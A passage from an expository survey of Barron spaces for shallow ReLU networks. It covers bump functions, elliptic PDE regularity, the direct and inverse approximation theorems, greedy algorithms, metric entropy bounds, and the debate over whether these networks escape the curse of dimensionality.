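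Membership isn't a local property either. Let the domain be the plane with the upper half of the x_2-axis, including the origin, removed, and let f be σ(x_2) to the right of the x_2-axis and 0 elsewhere. Every point of the domain has a small disk around it on which f is a Barron function. But f isn't a Barron function on the whole domain, because its crease along the positive x_1-axis would have to continue along the negative x_1-axis, where f is 0.

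Curved changes of coordinates do not preserve the space. For example, replacing x_2 by x_2 − x_1² turns the neuron σ(x_2) into σ(x_2 − x_1²), which is not a Barron function because its kink lies along a parabola. E and Wojtowytsch prove that affine maps are the only smooth changes of coordinates with smooth inverses that keep every Barron function in the space, because any other such change gives some neuron a curved kink.

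### Barron functions that vanish outside a ball

E and Wojtowytsch left open whether a nonzero Barron function of two or more inputs can vanish outside a bounded region, which no finite shallow ReLU network can do. But they found, for every k, nonzero Barron functions that decay at least as fast as |x|^(-(2k+1)).

In every dimension, Barron space contains every infinitely smooth function with bounded support. Wojtowytsch (2022) points out in *Optimal bump functions for shallow ReLU networks* that this follows from the Radon transform approach of Ongie and colleagues.

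With three inputs, the bump (1 − |x|²)² from the Radon transform example is one such function, and we can build a simpler one by hand. A coordinate of a random unit vector in three dimensions is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Let A_b(x) be the average of σ(ν·x − b) over all unit vectors ν. It is 0 for |x| ≤ b and (|x| − b)²/(4|x|) beyond. Now take

f = 1 − 6A_0 + 8A_(1/2) − 2A_1.

At the origin, f = 1. For r = |x| ≥ 1, the last three terms add up to [−6r² + 8(r − 1/2)² − 2(r − 1)²]/(4r) = −1, so f = 0. The neurons have creases at distances 0, 1/2 and 1 from the origin, facing in all directions, and their contributions cancel outside the ball. Including the biases and the constant, the norm is at most 1 + 6 + 12 + 4 = 23.

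Wojtowytsch shows that for every odd d, the radial function with the smallest weight-decay penalty among those that equal 1 at the origin and 0 outside the unit ball has this form, with (d + 3)/2 distances. The penalty grows in proportion to d, and the steepest slope grows like √d. If the function has to equal 1 on a whole ball of radius ε, the penalty grows at least like

ε² √d (1 − ε²)^(-(d+1)/2).

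For ε = 1/2, increasing the number of inputs from 11 to 101 multiplies this expression by more than a million, while the penalty for a function that only has to reach 1 at the origin grows about ninefold. A second hidden layer removes the exponential growth.

### Solutions of differential equations

Researchers use neural networks to solve partial differential equations with many variables, where a grid would need far too many points. A shallow network can be efficient only if it can approximate the solution well with moderate weights. Because the solution is not known in advance, researchers ask whether it is in Barron space whenever the equation's data are. Most results concern elliptic equations, which describe equilibrium states such as a steady temperature.

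For the simplest equations without a boundary, the Fourier transform shows when the solution is a Barron function. An example is −Δu + u = f on all of R^d. The transform turns −Δ into multiplication by |ω|², so û(ω) = f̂(ω)/(1 + |ω|²). Since (1 + |ω|)² ≤ 2(1 + |ω|²), the spectral Barron norm of u of order s + 2 is at most twice the norm of f of order s, in every dimension. If |f̂| has a finite integral, which is the case s = 0, then u belongs to the spectral space of order 2 and is a Barron function on every bounded domain.

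Equations whose coefficients vary from place to place involve products of the coefficients with u and its derivatives. The spectral spaces handle these products better than the ReLU space does. The product of two waves with frequencies ω and η combines waves with frequencies ω + η and ω − η, and 1 + |ω ± η| ≤ (1 + |ω|)(1 + |η|), so products stay in the space. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regularity of Second-Order Elliptic PDEs in Spectral Barron Spaces*, prove a regularity theorem for second-order elliptic equations on R^d in these spaces. *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces* describes a weaker result on R^d for coefficients in the ReLU space. Some Barron function approximates the solution and its gradient to within ε, but the bound on that function's norm is comparable to exp(C log²(1/ε)), which grows slightly faster than any power of 1/ε.

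The first studies of the question, by Lu, Lu and Wang, by Lu and Lu, and by E and Wojtowytsch, treated the Poisson equation −Δu = f and the Schrödinger equation on the unit cube, according to *Barron Space Representations for Elliptic PDEs with Homogeneous Boundary Conditions* (2025). They used Neumann conditions, which require the slope of u across the boundary to be zero. For the Poisson equation, a short calculation gives the dependence on d. Expand f in products of cosines,

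f(x) = the sum of f_k cos(πk_1x_1) … cos(πk_dx_d),

where k runs over lists of d whole numbers, not all zero. Every term already satisfies the boundary condition, and to solve the equation we divide f_k by π²|k|². Each product of cosines is an average of waves whose frequencies have l1 norm π‖k‖_1. The second-order Fourier condition therefore multiplies the k-th coefficient of u by π²‖k‖_1², and ‖k‖_1² ≤ d|k|². If S is the sum of all |f_k|, the second-order sum for u is at most dS. The bound from the Fourier condition then gives

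‖u‖_B ≤ (2d + 0.21)S,

with the l1 norm of the weights. For 100 variables this is about 200S. The same 2025 paper lists more recent results for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of control theory and for the electronic Schrödinger equation.

Prescribing the values of u on the boundary, known as Dirichlet conditions, is harder. *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces* gives an example with a single neuron as boundary data. In the half-plane x_2 > 0, the function

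u(x) = (1/π)[x_1 arctan(x_1/x_2) − x_2 log|x|] + x_1/2

is harmonic, meaning that Δu = 0, and it equals σ(x_1) on the boundary. Directly above the kink, at x_1 = 0, it equals x_2 log(1/x_2)/π. Its average slope between the boundary and height x_2 is log(1/x_2)/π, which grows without limit as x_2 shrinks. So u isn't Lipschitz and can't be a Barron function. Another harmonic function with the same boundary values doesn't help, because near the kink it differs from u only by a smooth function. Deeper ReLU networks with bounded weights are also Lipschitz, so they can't represent the solution either.

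But the slope grows very slowly. At a height of one millionth, the average slope is only 4.4. Replacing log|x| by ½ log(|x|² + ε²) keeps the boundary values and limits the slope. For any Barron boundary data on a rectangle, the paper constructs Barron functions that match the boundary values exactly and are within a multiple of ε of the solution everywhere. Their norms are proportional to log(1/ε), so going from an accuracy of 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the bound on the norm. The paper proves these results only for rectangles in two dimensions and half-spaces in any dimension. Curved boundaries are difficult because the standard methods straighten the boundary with a change of coordinates or cut the solution into local pieces, and neither operation keeps a function in the Barron space.

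A function on the boundary of a rectangle extends to a Barron function exactly when it is continuous and its slope along each of the four sides has finite total variation. The paper then bounds the error of the Deep Ritz method, which finds u by minimising an energy over networks, with a penalty for wrong boundary values. For harmonic functions on a rectangle, a network with m neurons that minimises this energy with suitable weight decay has a squared error, including the error in the gradient, of order (log m)/√m. This bound requires many more than m² sample points. *Solving the Poisson Equation with Dirichlet data by shallow ReLU^α-networks* (2024) extends part of this theory to powers of ReLU.

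## Why finite networks approximate Barron functions, and the converse

Most Barron functions, the Gaussian among them, need infinitely many neurons for an exact representation. The direct approximation theorem limits the error that remains when a network has only m neurons. E and colleagues prove that for every Barron function f on the unit cube, every data distribution P and every m, some network f_m with m neurons satisfies

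‖f − f_m‖² ≤ 3‖f‖_B²/m

and has a path norm of at most 2‖f‖_B. Here ‖f − f_m‖ is the L2 error under P.

### Drawing the neurons at random

An integral representation makes f(x) the average output of a population of neurons with distribution π. A pollster estimates the average opinion of a population by asking a random sample, and the proof does the same with neurons:

1. Choose a π that represents f and for which the average of |a|²(|w| + |b|)² is at most (1 + ε)‖f‖_B², with ε below 1/5. Such a π exists because the Barron norms for p = 1 and p = 2 are equal.
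2. Draw m neurons independently from π and let f_m be their average. At a fixed input x, the output of each neuron is a random number with mean f(x).
3. The variance of an average of m independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by m. The variance of one draw is at most its mean square, and on the cube no neuron's output exceeds its size |a|(|w| + |b|). The expected squared error at x is therefore at most (1 + ε)‖f‖_B²/m.
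4. This bound is the same for every x, so it also holds for the average over P, which is the squared L2 error. The expected path norm is at most (1 + ε)‖f‖_B.
5. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k. The squared error therefore reaches 3‖f‖_B²/m with probability at most (1 + ε)/3, and the path norm reaches 2‖f‖_B with probability at most (1 + ε)/2. These probabilities add up to less than 1, so some draw avoids both.

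The factors 3 and 2 come only from the last step, and we can avoid them for ReLU. Some representation of f attains the norm, and we can arrange for all its neurons to have size exactly ‖f‖_B. Every draw then has path norm ‖f‖_B, and at least one has squared error no larger than the average, which is at most ‖f‖_B²/m.

### Two examples

Suppose that f has norm 10 and we want an L2 error of 0.1. The theorem guarantees that m = 3 · 10²/0.1² = 30,000 neurons are enough, or 10,000 with the sharper constant. This number grows a hundredfold for an error of 0.01, and it quadruples if the norm doubles. Fewer neurons are often enough. For example, 10σ(x_1) also has norm 10, but a single neuron represents it exactly.

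For x² on [0, 1] we can compute the sampling error exactly. In the representation of x² from earlier, a = 2, w = 1 and b = −t with t uniform on [0, 1], so a random network has the form

f_m(x) = (2/m)[σ(x − t_1) + … + σ(x − t_m)],

with m random kinks. At x = 1, each neuron outputs 2(1 − t_i), which is uniform between 0 and 2. It has mean 1 and variance 1/3, so the root-mean-square error there is √(1/(3m)), or about 0.058 for m = 100. At other inputs the variance is 4x³/3 − x⁴, which is smaller and averages 2/15. The root-mean-square L2 error for 100 neurons is therefore about 0.037.

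The theorem only guarantees that 100 neurons can approximate a function of norm 3 with an error of at most 0.52. The bound is this loose because the proof replaces the variance of a neuron with its squared size, and a neuron with a negative bias never outputs as much as its size.

Random kinks are a poor choice with one input. They leave gaps in some places and crowd together in others, whereas 100 evenly spaced kinks bring the largest error down to 0.000025. With many inputs, however, an even grid of inner weights needs exponentially many points, and random sampling works as before. (Combining the two gives rates somewhat faster than m^(-1/2), but the gain shrinks as d grows.)

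### Where the dimension went

The proof uses only the variance of a single number, the output of a random neuron at x, so it doesn't matter whether that neuron has 3 parameters or 102. E and colleagues compare this with numerical integration, where grid rules such as the trapezoidal rule suffer from the curse of dimensionality but Monte Carlo sampling does not. The number of parameters, (d + 2)m, still grows with d, but only linearly if the norm stays fixed.

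The norm, however, often doesn't stay fixed as the dimension d grows. In *Approximation and Learning by Greedy Algorithms*, Barron, Cohen and colleagues (2008) call the common claim that such results break the curse of dimensionality "not exactly true", because a finite norm is a stricter condition in higher dimensions. For instance, the larger d is, the faster the Fourier transform must decay for the integral C_f to be finite.

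The available bounds on the norm can also be far too large. For the Gaussian of width 1 with 100 inputs, the Fourier condition bounds the Barron norm by 12,808. With this bound, the theorem requires about 49 billion neurons to guarantee an error of 0.1. But under the uniform distribution on the cube, the zero function approximates this Gaussian with an error of less than 10^(-6).

The dimension can also come in through the way one measures the error:

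- **Volume instead of probability.** Barron points out that if one integrates the squared error over a region instead of averaging it, the bound picks up the region's volume as a factor. For the cube [−1, 1]^100 this factor is 2^100.
- **Unbounded data.** For data on all of R^d, E and Wojtowytsch replace the bound on the inputs by their mean square, which multiplies the L2 error bound by √(E|x|² + 1). For standard normal data with 100 inputs and Euclidean lengths, this is about 10.
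- **Largest error instead of average error.** A random network then has to be accurate at all inputs at once. E and colleagues bound the uniform error by a constant times ‖f‖_B√((d + 1)/m), so the number of neurons in the bound grows in proportion to d + 1.

### The lemma of Maurey, Jones and Barron

The sampling argument predates Barron spaces and isn't specific to neurons. Barron used it in 1993 as a lemma about Hilbert spaces, and he credits the lemma to Bernard Maurey. A Hilbert space is a complete space whose norm comes from an inner product. In L2, the inner product ⟨f, g⟩ is the average of f(x)g(x) over the data.

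Let G be a set of elements with norm at most b, and let f lie in the closed convex hull of G, so that weighted averages of elements of G come arbitrarily close to f. Then for every m and every c > b² − ‖f‖², some average f_m of m elements of G satisfies

‖f − f_m‖² ≤ c/m.

To prove this, we take a weighted average of finitely many elements that is very close to f, and draw m elements at random using its weights as the probabilities. The term −‖f‖² appears because a variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean.

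For a Barron function, G consists of the neurons of size ‖f‖_B and their negatives, and b = ‖f‖_B. The lemma then gives the direct theorem with the sharper constants. It only requires f to lie in the convex hull, so it also covers functions without an integral representation, such as the step in the hull of the sigmoids. Barron's main step was to show that functions with finite C_f lie in the required hull.

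*Optimal Convergence Rates for the Orthogonal Greedy Algorithm* (Siegel and Xu, 2021) notes that the rate m^(-1/2) is the best possible for a general set G, up to a constant. For example, suppose G is orthonormal, and let f be the average of 2m of its elements. Any combination of m elements of G omits at least m of the terms in f, each of length 1/(2m), so its squared error is at least 1/(4m).

### Adding one neuron at a time

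Random sampling requires a distribution π that represents f, which we rarely have. Lee Jones proved that one can also reach the rate by building the network neuron by neuron. In Barron's version, each step shrinks the current network by a factor α between 0 and 1 and adds one new element g of G:

f_m = αf_(m−1) + (1 − α)g,

where α and g make the error as small as possible. To see why this works, let e be the squared error before the step and let V = b² − ‖f‖². Suppose we drew g at random from a representation of f instead of choosing the best one. The new error would be

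α(f_(m−1) − f) + (1 − α)(g − f).

The second term has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes on average and the expected squared error is at most α²e + (1 − α)²V. The best g does at least as well as the average g. With α = V/(V + e), the squared error after the step is therefore at most eV/(e + V), whose reciprocal is 1/e + 1/V. So each new neuron adds at least 1/V to the reciprocal of the squared error, and after m neurons the squared error is at most V/m. Barron shows that this rate still holds when the search in each step is inexact, as long as the squared error comes within a constant multiple of 1/m² of the minimum.

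Such methods are called greedy algorithms because each step takes the best available improvement without looking ahead. The three main versions differ in how they treat existing neurons. The residual in the table is f − f_(m−1), the difference between f and the current network.

| Method | Each step | Guaranteed error, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed greedy | Shrink the current network and add one neuron | m^(-1/2) |
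| Orthogonal greedy | Add the neuron with the largest inner product with the residual, then refit all outer weights by least squares | m^(-1/2) |
| Pure greedy | Add a multiple of that neuron and leave the others unchanged | m^(-0.182) |

These rates hold for any bounded set G. Siegel and Xu cite a set G for which the pure version's error falls no faster than m^(-0.1898), so its slow rate is not just a weakness of the proofs. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes about 186,000 times as many terms, compared with 100 times at the rate m^(-1/2). Taking only a small fraction of each step, as gradient boosting does, improves the proven rate to about m^(-0.305).

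For ReLU neurons, Siegel and Xu prove that the orthogonal version converges faster than m^(-1/2). But refitting can make the outer weights very large. Siegel and Xu construct a set G for which the approximations have arbitrarily large variation norm, even though the target's norm is at most 1. Barron's relaxed version avoids this because every f_m is a weighted average of elements of G, so its path norm is at most ‖f‖_B.

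Each greedy step still has to find the best inner weights and bias for the new neuron. Barron warns that the error can have many local minima in these parameters. Trying every neuron on a grid of spacing δ would take on the order of (1/δ)^d trials. He concludes that his results avoid the curse of dimensionality for accuracy but not for computation.

### The inverse theorem

The direct theorem starts from a Barron function and finds networks. The inverse approximation theorem starts from networks. Suppose that f_1, f_2, f_3, … are networks of any widths whose path norms are all at most Q, and that f_m(x) converges to f(x) at every x in the cube, where f is continuous. Then f is a Barron function and ‖f‖_B ≤ Q. The proof by E and colleagues has four steps:

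1. Rescale the neurons of each network so that |w| + |b| = 1. Then redistribute the mass so that all outer weights in the network have the same absolute value, which is the path norm. Each network is now a probability distribution π_m on the set K of triples with |a| ≤ Q and |w| + |b| = 1.
2. K is closed and bounded. By Prokhorov's theorem, the sequence π_1, π_2, π_3, … therefore has a subsequence that converges to a probability distribution π on K, in the sense that the average of every continuous function converges.
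3. Fix an input x. The output aσ(w·x + b) is a continuous function of (a, w, b), so along the subsequence f_m(x) converges to f_π(x). It also converges to f(x), and hence f = f_π.
4. Every neuron in K has size at most Q, so π represents f at a cost of at most Q.

For x², the m evenly spaced kinks are equal point masses, and taking the limit in step 2 spreads the mass evenly over the interval.

The limit can have a smaller norm than the networks. For example, σ(x − 0.5) − σ(x − 0.5 − 1/m) has path norm 3 + 1/m, but it never exceeds 1/m, so it converges to the zero function as m grows. In the measures that represent these networks, a positive and a negative mass move together and cancel in the limit.

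E and Wojtowytsch prove that on a bounded domain, every sequence of networks with bounded path norm has a subsequence that converges uniformly to a Barron function, even if the full sequence does not converge.

### Why the weights have to stay bounded

Without the bound Q, the outer weights can grow without limit, so K is no longer bounded and step 2 fails. The inverse theorem itself also fails without Q, because universal approximation lets networks with unrestricted weights converge to any continuous function, including those outside the Barron space. By the inverse theorem, the path norms of networks converging to such a function must grow to infinity.

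The function √x on [0, 1] shows how this happens. It is not a Barron function, because its slope is unbounded near 0. Joining the points of its graph at 0, 1/m, 2/m, …, 1 with straight lines gives a network with m neurons whose largest error is 1/(4√m), at x = 1/(4m). The first segment has slope √m, and the path norm of the whole network is about 2√m.

| Neurons m | Largest error | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
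| 100 | 0.025 | about 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.0025 | about 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00025 | about 2,000 |

The networks approximate √x well, but they need ever larger weights to do so.

### The two theorems together

With the sharper constants, the direct and inverse theorems together imply that networks with path norm at most Q can approximate a continuous function f arbitrarily well if and only if ‖f‖_B ≤ Q. The Barron norm is thus the smallest bound on the path norm that still allows networks to converge to f. If networks with bounded path norm converge to f, however slowly, then f is a Barron function, and other networks with the same bound converge to it at least as fast as m^(-1/2), where m is the number of neurons.

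The Barron space is the smallest Banach space that contains all finite networks and whose unit ball is closed under L2 limits. E and Wojtowytsch describe it as the smallest without the second condition, but the infinite series of neurons with finite total size form a smaller Banach space that also contains all finite networks.

Networks can approximate a function at the rate m^(-1/2) even if it isn't a Barron function, as the sine series with a Weierstrass slope showed. The function √x isn't in the space either, but the L2 error of its networks under the uniform distribution is only about 0.18/m, which falls faster than the direct theorem guarantees.

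Barron and colleagues extend the greedy bounds to targets outside the space. If the elements of G have length 1 and ‖h‖_G is the variation norm for G, the orthogonal greedy algorithm satisfies

‖f − f_m‖² ≤ ‖f − h‖² + 4‖h‖_G²/m

for every h with finite norm, and the algorithm doesn't need to know h. A better approximation h usually has a larger norm, so the best choice of h changes with m. For functions that lie between L2 and the variation space in a precise sense, this gives rates m^(-s) with s between 0 and 1/2.

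They also determine which functions have the rate m^(-1/2) when the elements of G form an orthonormal basis, as sines and cosines do. The best approximation with m terms keeps the m coefficients largest in absolute value. Its error falls at least as fast as m^(-1/2) exactly when the j-th largest absolute value is at most a constant times 1/j, whereas a finite variation norm requires the absolute values to have a finite sum. A function with coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3, … has an error of about 1/√m, but its variation norm is infinite because the coefficients have an infinite sum.

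## The best possible rates, and whether they escape the curse of dimensionality

Random sampling guarantees an error of order m^(-1/2) for every Barron function. For x² on [0, 1], evenly spacing the kinks reduces the error to order m^(-2). Some improvement over random sampling is possible in every dimension, but it shrinks as d grows. In high dimension the best guaranteed rate is only slightly better than m^(-1/2), and mathematicians disagree about whether this means that shallow networks escape the curse of dimensionality.

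### Sampling within small cells

Drawing all the neurons independently is wasteful, because neurons with similar inner weights compute similar functions. On the unit cube, if the inner weights and biases of two neurons differ by h in total, their outputs differ by at most h. We can therefore divide the sphere of inner weights into small cells and sample neurons from each cell separately.

Suppose a function has Barron norm 1 and, for simplicity, only positive outer weights. Let p_j be the mass its representation puts on cell j. We draw p_j·m neurons from that cell, rounded up, and give them a total weight of p_j. With m cells, rounding up at most doubles the number of neurons. Each cell then has exactly the right weight, so the only error comes from which neurons we draw within the cells. If no two neurons in a cell are more than h apart, cell j adds at most p_j²h²/(p_j·m) = p_j·h²/m to the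 expected squared error. The masses p_j sum to 1, so the total is at most h²/m and the error is at most h/√m.

The sphere of inner weights has d dimensions, so dividing it into m cells gives each cell a width h of order m^(-1/d). The error is then of order m^(-1/2 − 1/d). For x², we can directly compare different ways of placing the kinks.

| Placement of m kinks | L2 error for x² | Error for m = 100 |
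|---|---|---|
| Independent and uniform on [0, 1] | 0.37 m^(-1/2) | 0.037 |
| One at random in each of m equal cells | about 0.41 m^(-3/2) | 0.00041 |
| Evenly spaced | about 0.11 m^(-2) | 0.000011 |

Sampling within cells is about 90 times more accurate than independent sampling here, but its error shrinks more slowly than the error with evenly spaced kinks.

### Fixed neurons and a small remainder

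Siegel and Xu (2022) close this gap in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-Widths* by using the fact that a neuron also changes smoothly as its inner weights move across a cell.

Suppose we replace the one-input neuron σ(x − 0.505) with the average of σ(x − 0.50) and σ(x − 0.51). The average equals the original neuron to the left of 0.50, where all three neurons are zero, and to the right of 0.51. Between those points, the two differ by a triangle of height 0.0025. For a cell of width h, the triangle's height and width are both of order h, so its L2 norm is of order h·√h = h^(3/2). By contrast, two neurons at opposite ends of the cell differ by h everywhere to the right of it.

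The same idea works with d inputs:

1. Divide the sphere into m cells of width h, of order m^(-1/d), and fix d + 1 neurons in each cell.
2. Write every neuron in the representation of f as a combination of the d + 1 fixed neurons in its cell, plus a remainder. The remainder matters only in a thin strip around the crease, and its L2 size is of order h^(3/2).
3. Add up all the combinations. Even if the representation has infinitely many neurons, the sum uses only the (d + 1)m fixed ones, so this part is exact.
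4. Draw m of the remainders at random. Sampling divides their size by √m, which leaves an error of order h^(3/2)/√m.

The resulting network has about (d + 2)m neurons, and its path norm is at most a constant times ‖f‖_B. Its error is of order m^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)).

For ReLU^k, Siegel and Xu interpolate with polynomials of degree k in the inner weights. Differentiating ReLU^k k times with respect to the bias gives a step function. Moving a step by h changes it by 1 on a strip of width h, which is a change of order √h in L2. The remainder is therefore of order h^(k + 1/2), and the exponent in the error bound is

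1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d).

| Inputs d | Exponent for ReLU | Factor in m to reduce the error tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 35 |
| 100 | 0.515 | 87 |

With the plain sampling rate, the factor in the last column would be 100 in every dimension.

For d = 1, evenly spaced kinks achieve the exponent 2 for x², and no other placement achieves a larger exponent. A network with m neurons is linear on at most m + 1 pieces of [0, 1]. On a piece of length ℓ, the best straight line approximates x² with a squared L2 error of ℓ⁵/180. The sum of these errors is smallest when all the pieces have the same length, so the network's L2 error is at least 0.074/(m + 1)².

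Unlike the rate from plain sampling, the faster rate requires a restriction on the data distribution P. A thin strip contributes little to the L2 error only if few inputs fall in it. That holds when the inputs are spread evenly over the domain, but P can also concentrate them near a crease.

### Counting functions with bits

To show that the exponent can't be improved, Siegel and Xu measure how many different functions the unit ball of the Barron space contains. Suppose we use q bits to describe a function from some set. There are 2^q possible messages, so we prepare a list of 2^q functions, one for each message, and send the message for the closest function on the list. With the best possible list, the worst-case error is the q-th entropy number of the set. How fast the entropy numbers fall as q grows measures the set's metric entropy.

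For numbers between 0 and 1, the error is 2^(-(q+1)), so every additional bit halves it. For sets of functions, the error falls only like a power of q. Siegel and Xu prove that for the unit ball of the Barron space, with the error in L2, it is of order

q^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)).

The harder half of the proof is to show that the ball really is this large. They do so by finding many nearly independent functions in it:

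1. Choose N^(d−1) well-separated directions, and for each direction cut the domain into N parallel strips. This gives q = N^d strips.
2. On each strip, place a function that varies only across the strip, with height and width of order 1/N. Its slope is of order 1 and changes by a bounded total amount, so its Barron norm is bounded no matter how large N is.
3. The L2 size of each function is its height times the square root of its width. This is of order N^(-3/2), or q^(-3/(2d)).
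4. Functions on strips with different directions overlap where the strips cross. Siegel and Xu choose a profile that oscillates in such a way that the overlaps nearly cancel, which makes the functions almost orthogonal.
5. The weighted averages of these q functions and their negatives form a q-dimensional octahedron. A comparison of volumes shows that 2^q balls can cover it only if their radius is at least of order q^(-1/2) times the size of the functions.

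Multiplying the sizes in steps 3 and 5 gives the stated order.

Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks*, explain why earlier lower bounds weren't sharp. Makovoz, and later Klusowski and Barron, used waves instead of strips. A wave with frequency ω has to be scaled down by about |ω|² to have norm 1, and q different waves need frequencies up to order q^(1/d). The scaled waves then have an L2 size of only q^(-2/d), so the argument couldn't rule out that networks reach the exponent 1/2 + 2/d. Makovoz had found a better bound for step functions with two inputs and conjectured that one exists in general. Siegel and Xu proved the conjecture.

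### From bits to neurons

We can encode a network as a message by writing down its weights. Suppose that networks with m neurons and bounded weights approximate every function in the unit ball to within m^(-α). Rounding each parameter to an accuracy of m^(-α−1) changes each neuron by an amount of that order, and so changes the whole network by order m^(-α). Each rounded parameter takes about (α + 1)log₂ m bits. For a million neurons and 100 inputs, this is about 30 bits, close to the 32 bits of a single-precision number.

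The whole network therefore takes on the order of m log m bits to describe, and it approximates f with an error of order m^(-α). No list of functions can do better than the entropy number allows, so α can't exceed 1/2 + 3/(2d).

The argument shows that the worst-case error is at least of order (m log m)^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)), while the construction achieves m^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)), so the bounds differ by a logarithmic factor. For ten inputs and a million neurons, log₂ m is about 20, and the factor is about 20^0.65 ≈ 7, apart from constants.

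The weights have to be bounded, since a large enough weight can encode any number of bits. Siegel and Xu only require each outer weight to stay below a fixed constant, so the path norm can grow in proportion to m, but the exponent still doesn't improve. For sigmoids of bounded variation, the corresponding limit is 1/2 + 1/(2d), even with arbitrarily large inner weights.

They also prove a lower bound for methods other than networks. If a method describes each function with N parameters that depend continuously on the function, its worst-case error on the unit ball is at least of order N^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)). This bound has no logarithmic gap.

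### The size of the spectral Barron ball

Metric entropy also measures how much the Fourier condition leaves out. For the spectral Barron space of order s, the entropy numbers of the unit ball fall like q^(-1/2 − s/d), up to logarithms. The space of order 2 lies inside the ReLU Barron space, whose entropy numbers fall more slowly, with exponent 1/2 + 3/(2d) instead of 1/2 + 2/d. The ratio of the ReLU Barron space's entropy numbers to those of the order-2 space therefore grows like q^(1/(2d)), again up to logarithms.

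Siegel and Xu conclude that the Fourier condition misses a significant part of the Barron space. Measured by entropy, the size of that part depends on the dimension. When q is a billion bits, q^(1/(2d)) is about 32 for three inputs but about 1.1 for 100 inputs. Entropy is a crude way to compare spaces, though, because it measures how large a space is, not which functions it contains. In every dimension, for example, the hat function of x_1 belongs to the ReLU space but not to the spectral one.

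Since the spectral ball is smaller, ReLU networks might approximate its functions faster. But the best known exponent for order 2 is still 1/2 + 3/(2d), the same as for the whole Barron space. DeVore and colleagues, in their work on weighted variation spaces, leave open whether the exponent for the spectral ball can be improved.

### The largest error

The uniform error matters because a bound on it holds for every data distribution, including those that concentrate near a crease. It is also harder to control than the L2 error. The triangle that remains after interpolation has a small L2 norm because it is narrow, but the uniform error depends only on its height, which is of order h.

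Klusowski and Barron obtained the uniform rate m^(-1/2 − 1/d) for ReLU and ReLU², up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU, Francis Bach had already derived a better exponent, 1/2 + 3/(2d), from a geometric result about zonotopes, which are polytopes formed by adding line segments. The distance a zonotope extends in each direction x is a sum of terms |w_i·x|, which is a shallow ReLU network with two neurons per segment. Geometers had studied how closely a zonotope with m segments can approximate a ball and other limits of zonotopes, and their result carries over to networks. Together with the entropy bound, Bach's rate determines the metric entropy of the Barron ball in the uniform norm, up to logarithmic factors.

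For higher powers of ReLU, the sharp uniform rate took longer to prove. The interpolation method of Siegel and Xu also works for errors in L^p, which average the p-th power of the error, but its exponent is 1/2 + (k + 1/p)/d. This is sharp for p = 2 and drops towards 1/2 + k/d as p grows. ReLU^k networks are now known to reach the p = 2 exponent, 1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d), in the uniform error for every k. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, credit this result to a 2023 paper by Siegel on zonoids, together with his earlier work with Xu. On the unit cube the uniform error is never smaller than the L2 error, so no better exponent is possible.

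### An exponent that never falls below 1/2

The case that Barron spaces escape the curse of dimensionality rests on comparing exponents. For functions with s derivatives, the exponent s/d tends to zero as d grows. With 100 inputs, halving the error takes about 10^30 times as many parameters for a function with one derivative, but only about 3.8 times as many neurons for a Barron function.

DeVore and colleagues argue from this that when d is large, membership in a smoothness class "is not a realistic assumption" about a function one hopes to learn. They consider membership in a Barron or variation space potentially realistic, because the rate there doesn't become arbitrarily slow as d grows.

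Mao and Xu object to counting parameters at all. They give a formula with only three parameters,

θ_1 cos(θ_2 cos(⌊θ_3 x⌋)),

where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down to a whole number. By choosing the three numbers well, we can bring this function as close as we like to any continuous function on [0, 1]. The parameter θ_3 sets the number of steps, θ_1 sets the overall height, and a suitable θ_2 puts every step at nearly the right level. All the information about the function is in the digits of θ_2. There are 10^100 different staircases with 100 steps and ten possible levels for each step, so the parameters need more than 332 bits to tell them apart, even though there are only three of them.

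Mao and Xu therefore compare methods by the number of bits. This changes little for shallow networks with bounded weights, because each parameter needs only about log m bits, but it changes the results for deep networks much more. On functions with r derivatives, some deep ReLU networks with N parameters reach an error of order N^(-2r/d), whose exponent is twice the classical one. But the weights in this construction can be so large that, by Mao and Xu's estimate, each parameter needs a number of bits of order N². The total is then of order N³ bits, and the exponent in terms of bits drops to 2r/(3d), below the r/d that polynomials achieve up to a logarithm. They acknowledge that a more careful construction might raise this exponent, but the metric entropy of the class rules out anything above r/d.

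### Two classes of the same size

For shallow networks, Mao and Xu's main argument is a comparison of metric entropies. The entropy numbers of the Sobolev ball with r derivatives fall like q^(-r/d). This matches the exponent 1/2 + (2k + 1)/(2d) of the ReLU^k Barron ball when

r = (d + 2k + 1)/2.

For ReLU, that is 3 derivatives with three inputs, 6.5 with ten inputs and 51.5 with 100 inputs. On this Sobolev class, polynomials with N coefficients have an error of order N^(-r/d) = N^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)), the same rate as shallow networks on the Barron space. So the exponent also stays above 1/2 for polynomials, provided that the smoothness grows with the dimension.

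Networks whose inner weights are fixed in advance, independently of the target, reach the same rate on this class. If we spread N inner weights evenly over the sphere and fit only the outer weights, which is a linear least-squares problem, the error is still of order N^(-1/2 − 3/(2d)).

Sparse grids are an older example of the same effect. They approximate functions on the cube with selected products of one-dimensional hat functions, and their error is of order N^(-2) in every dimension, up to logarithms. The functions must have square-integrable mixed derivatives, up to the one that differentiates twice in each of the d variables. Mao and Xu point out that this class has essentially the same metric entropy as the class of functions with 2d derivatives, for which polynomials also reach N^(-2).

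They conclude that dimension-independent rates come from the small size of the target class rather than from any intrinsic advantage of networks. They propose speaking of a "curse of bit complexity" instead of the curse of dimensionality.

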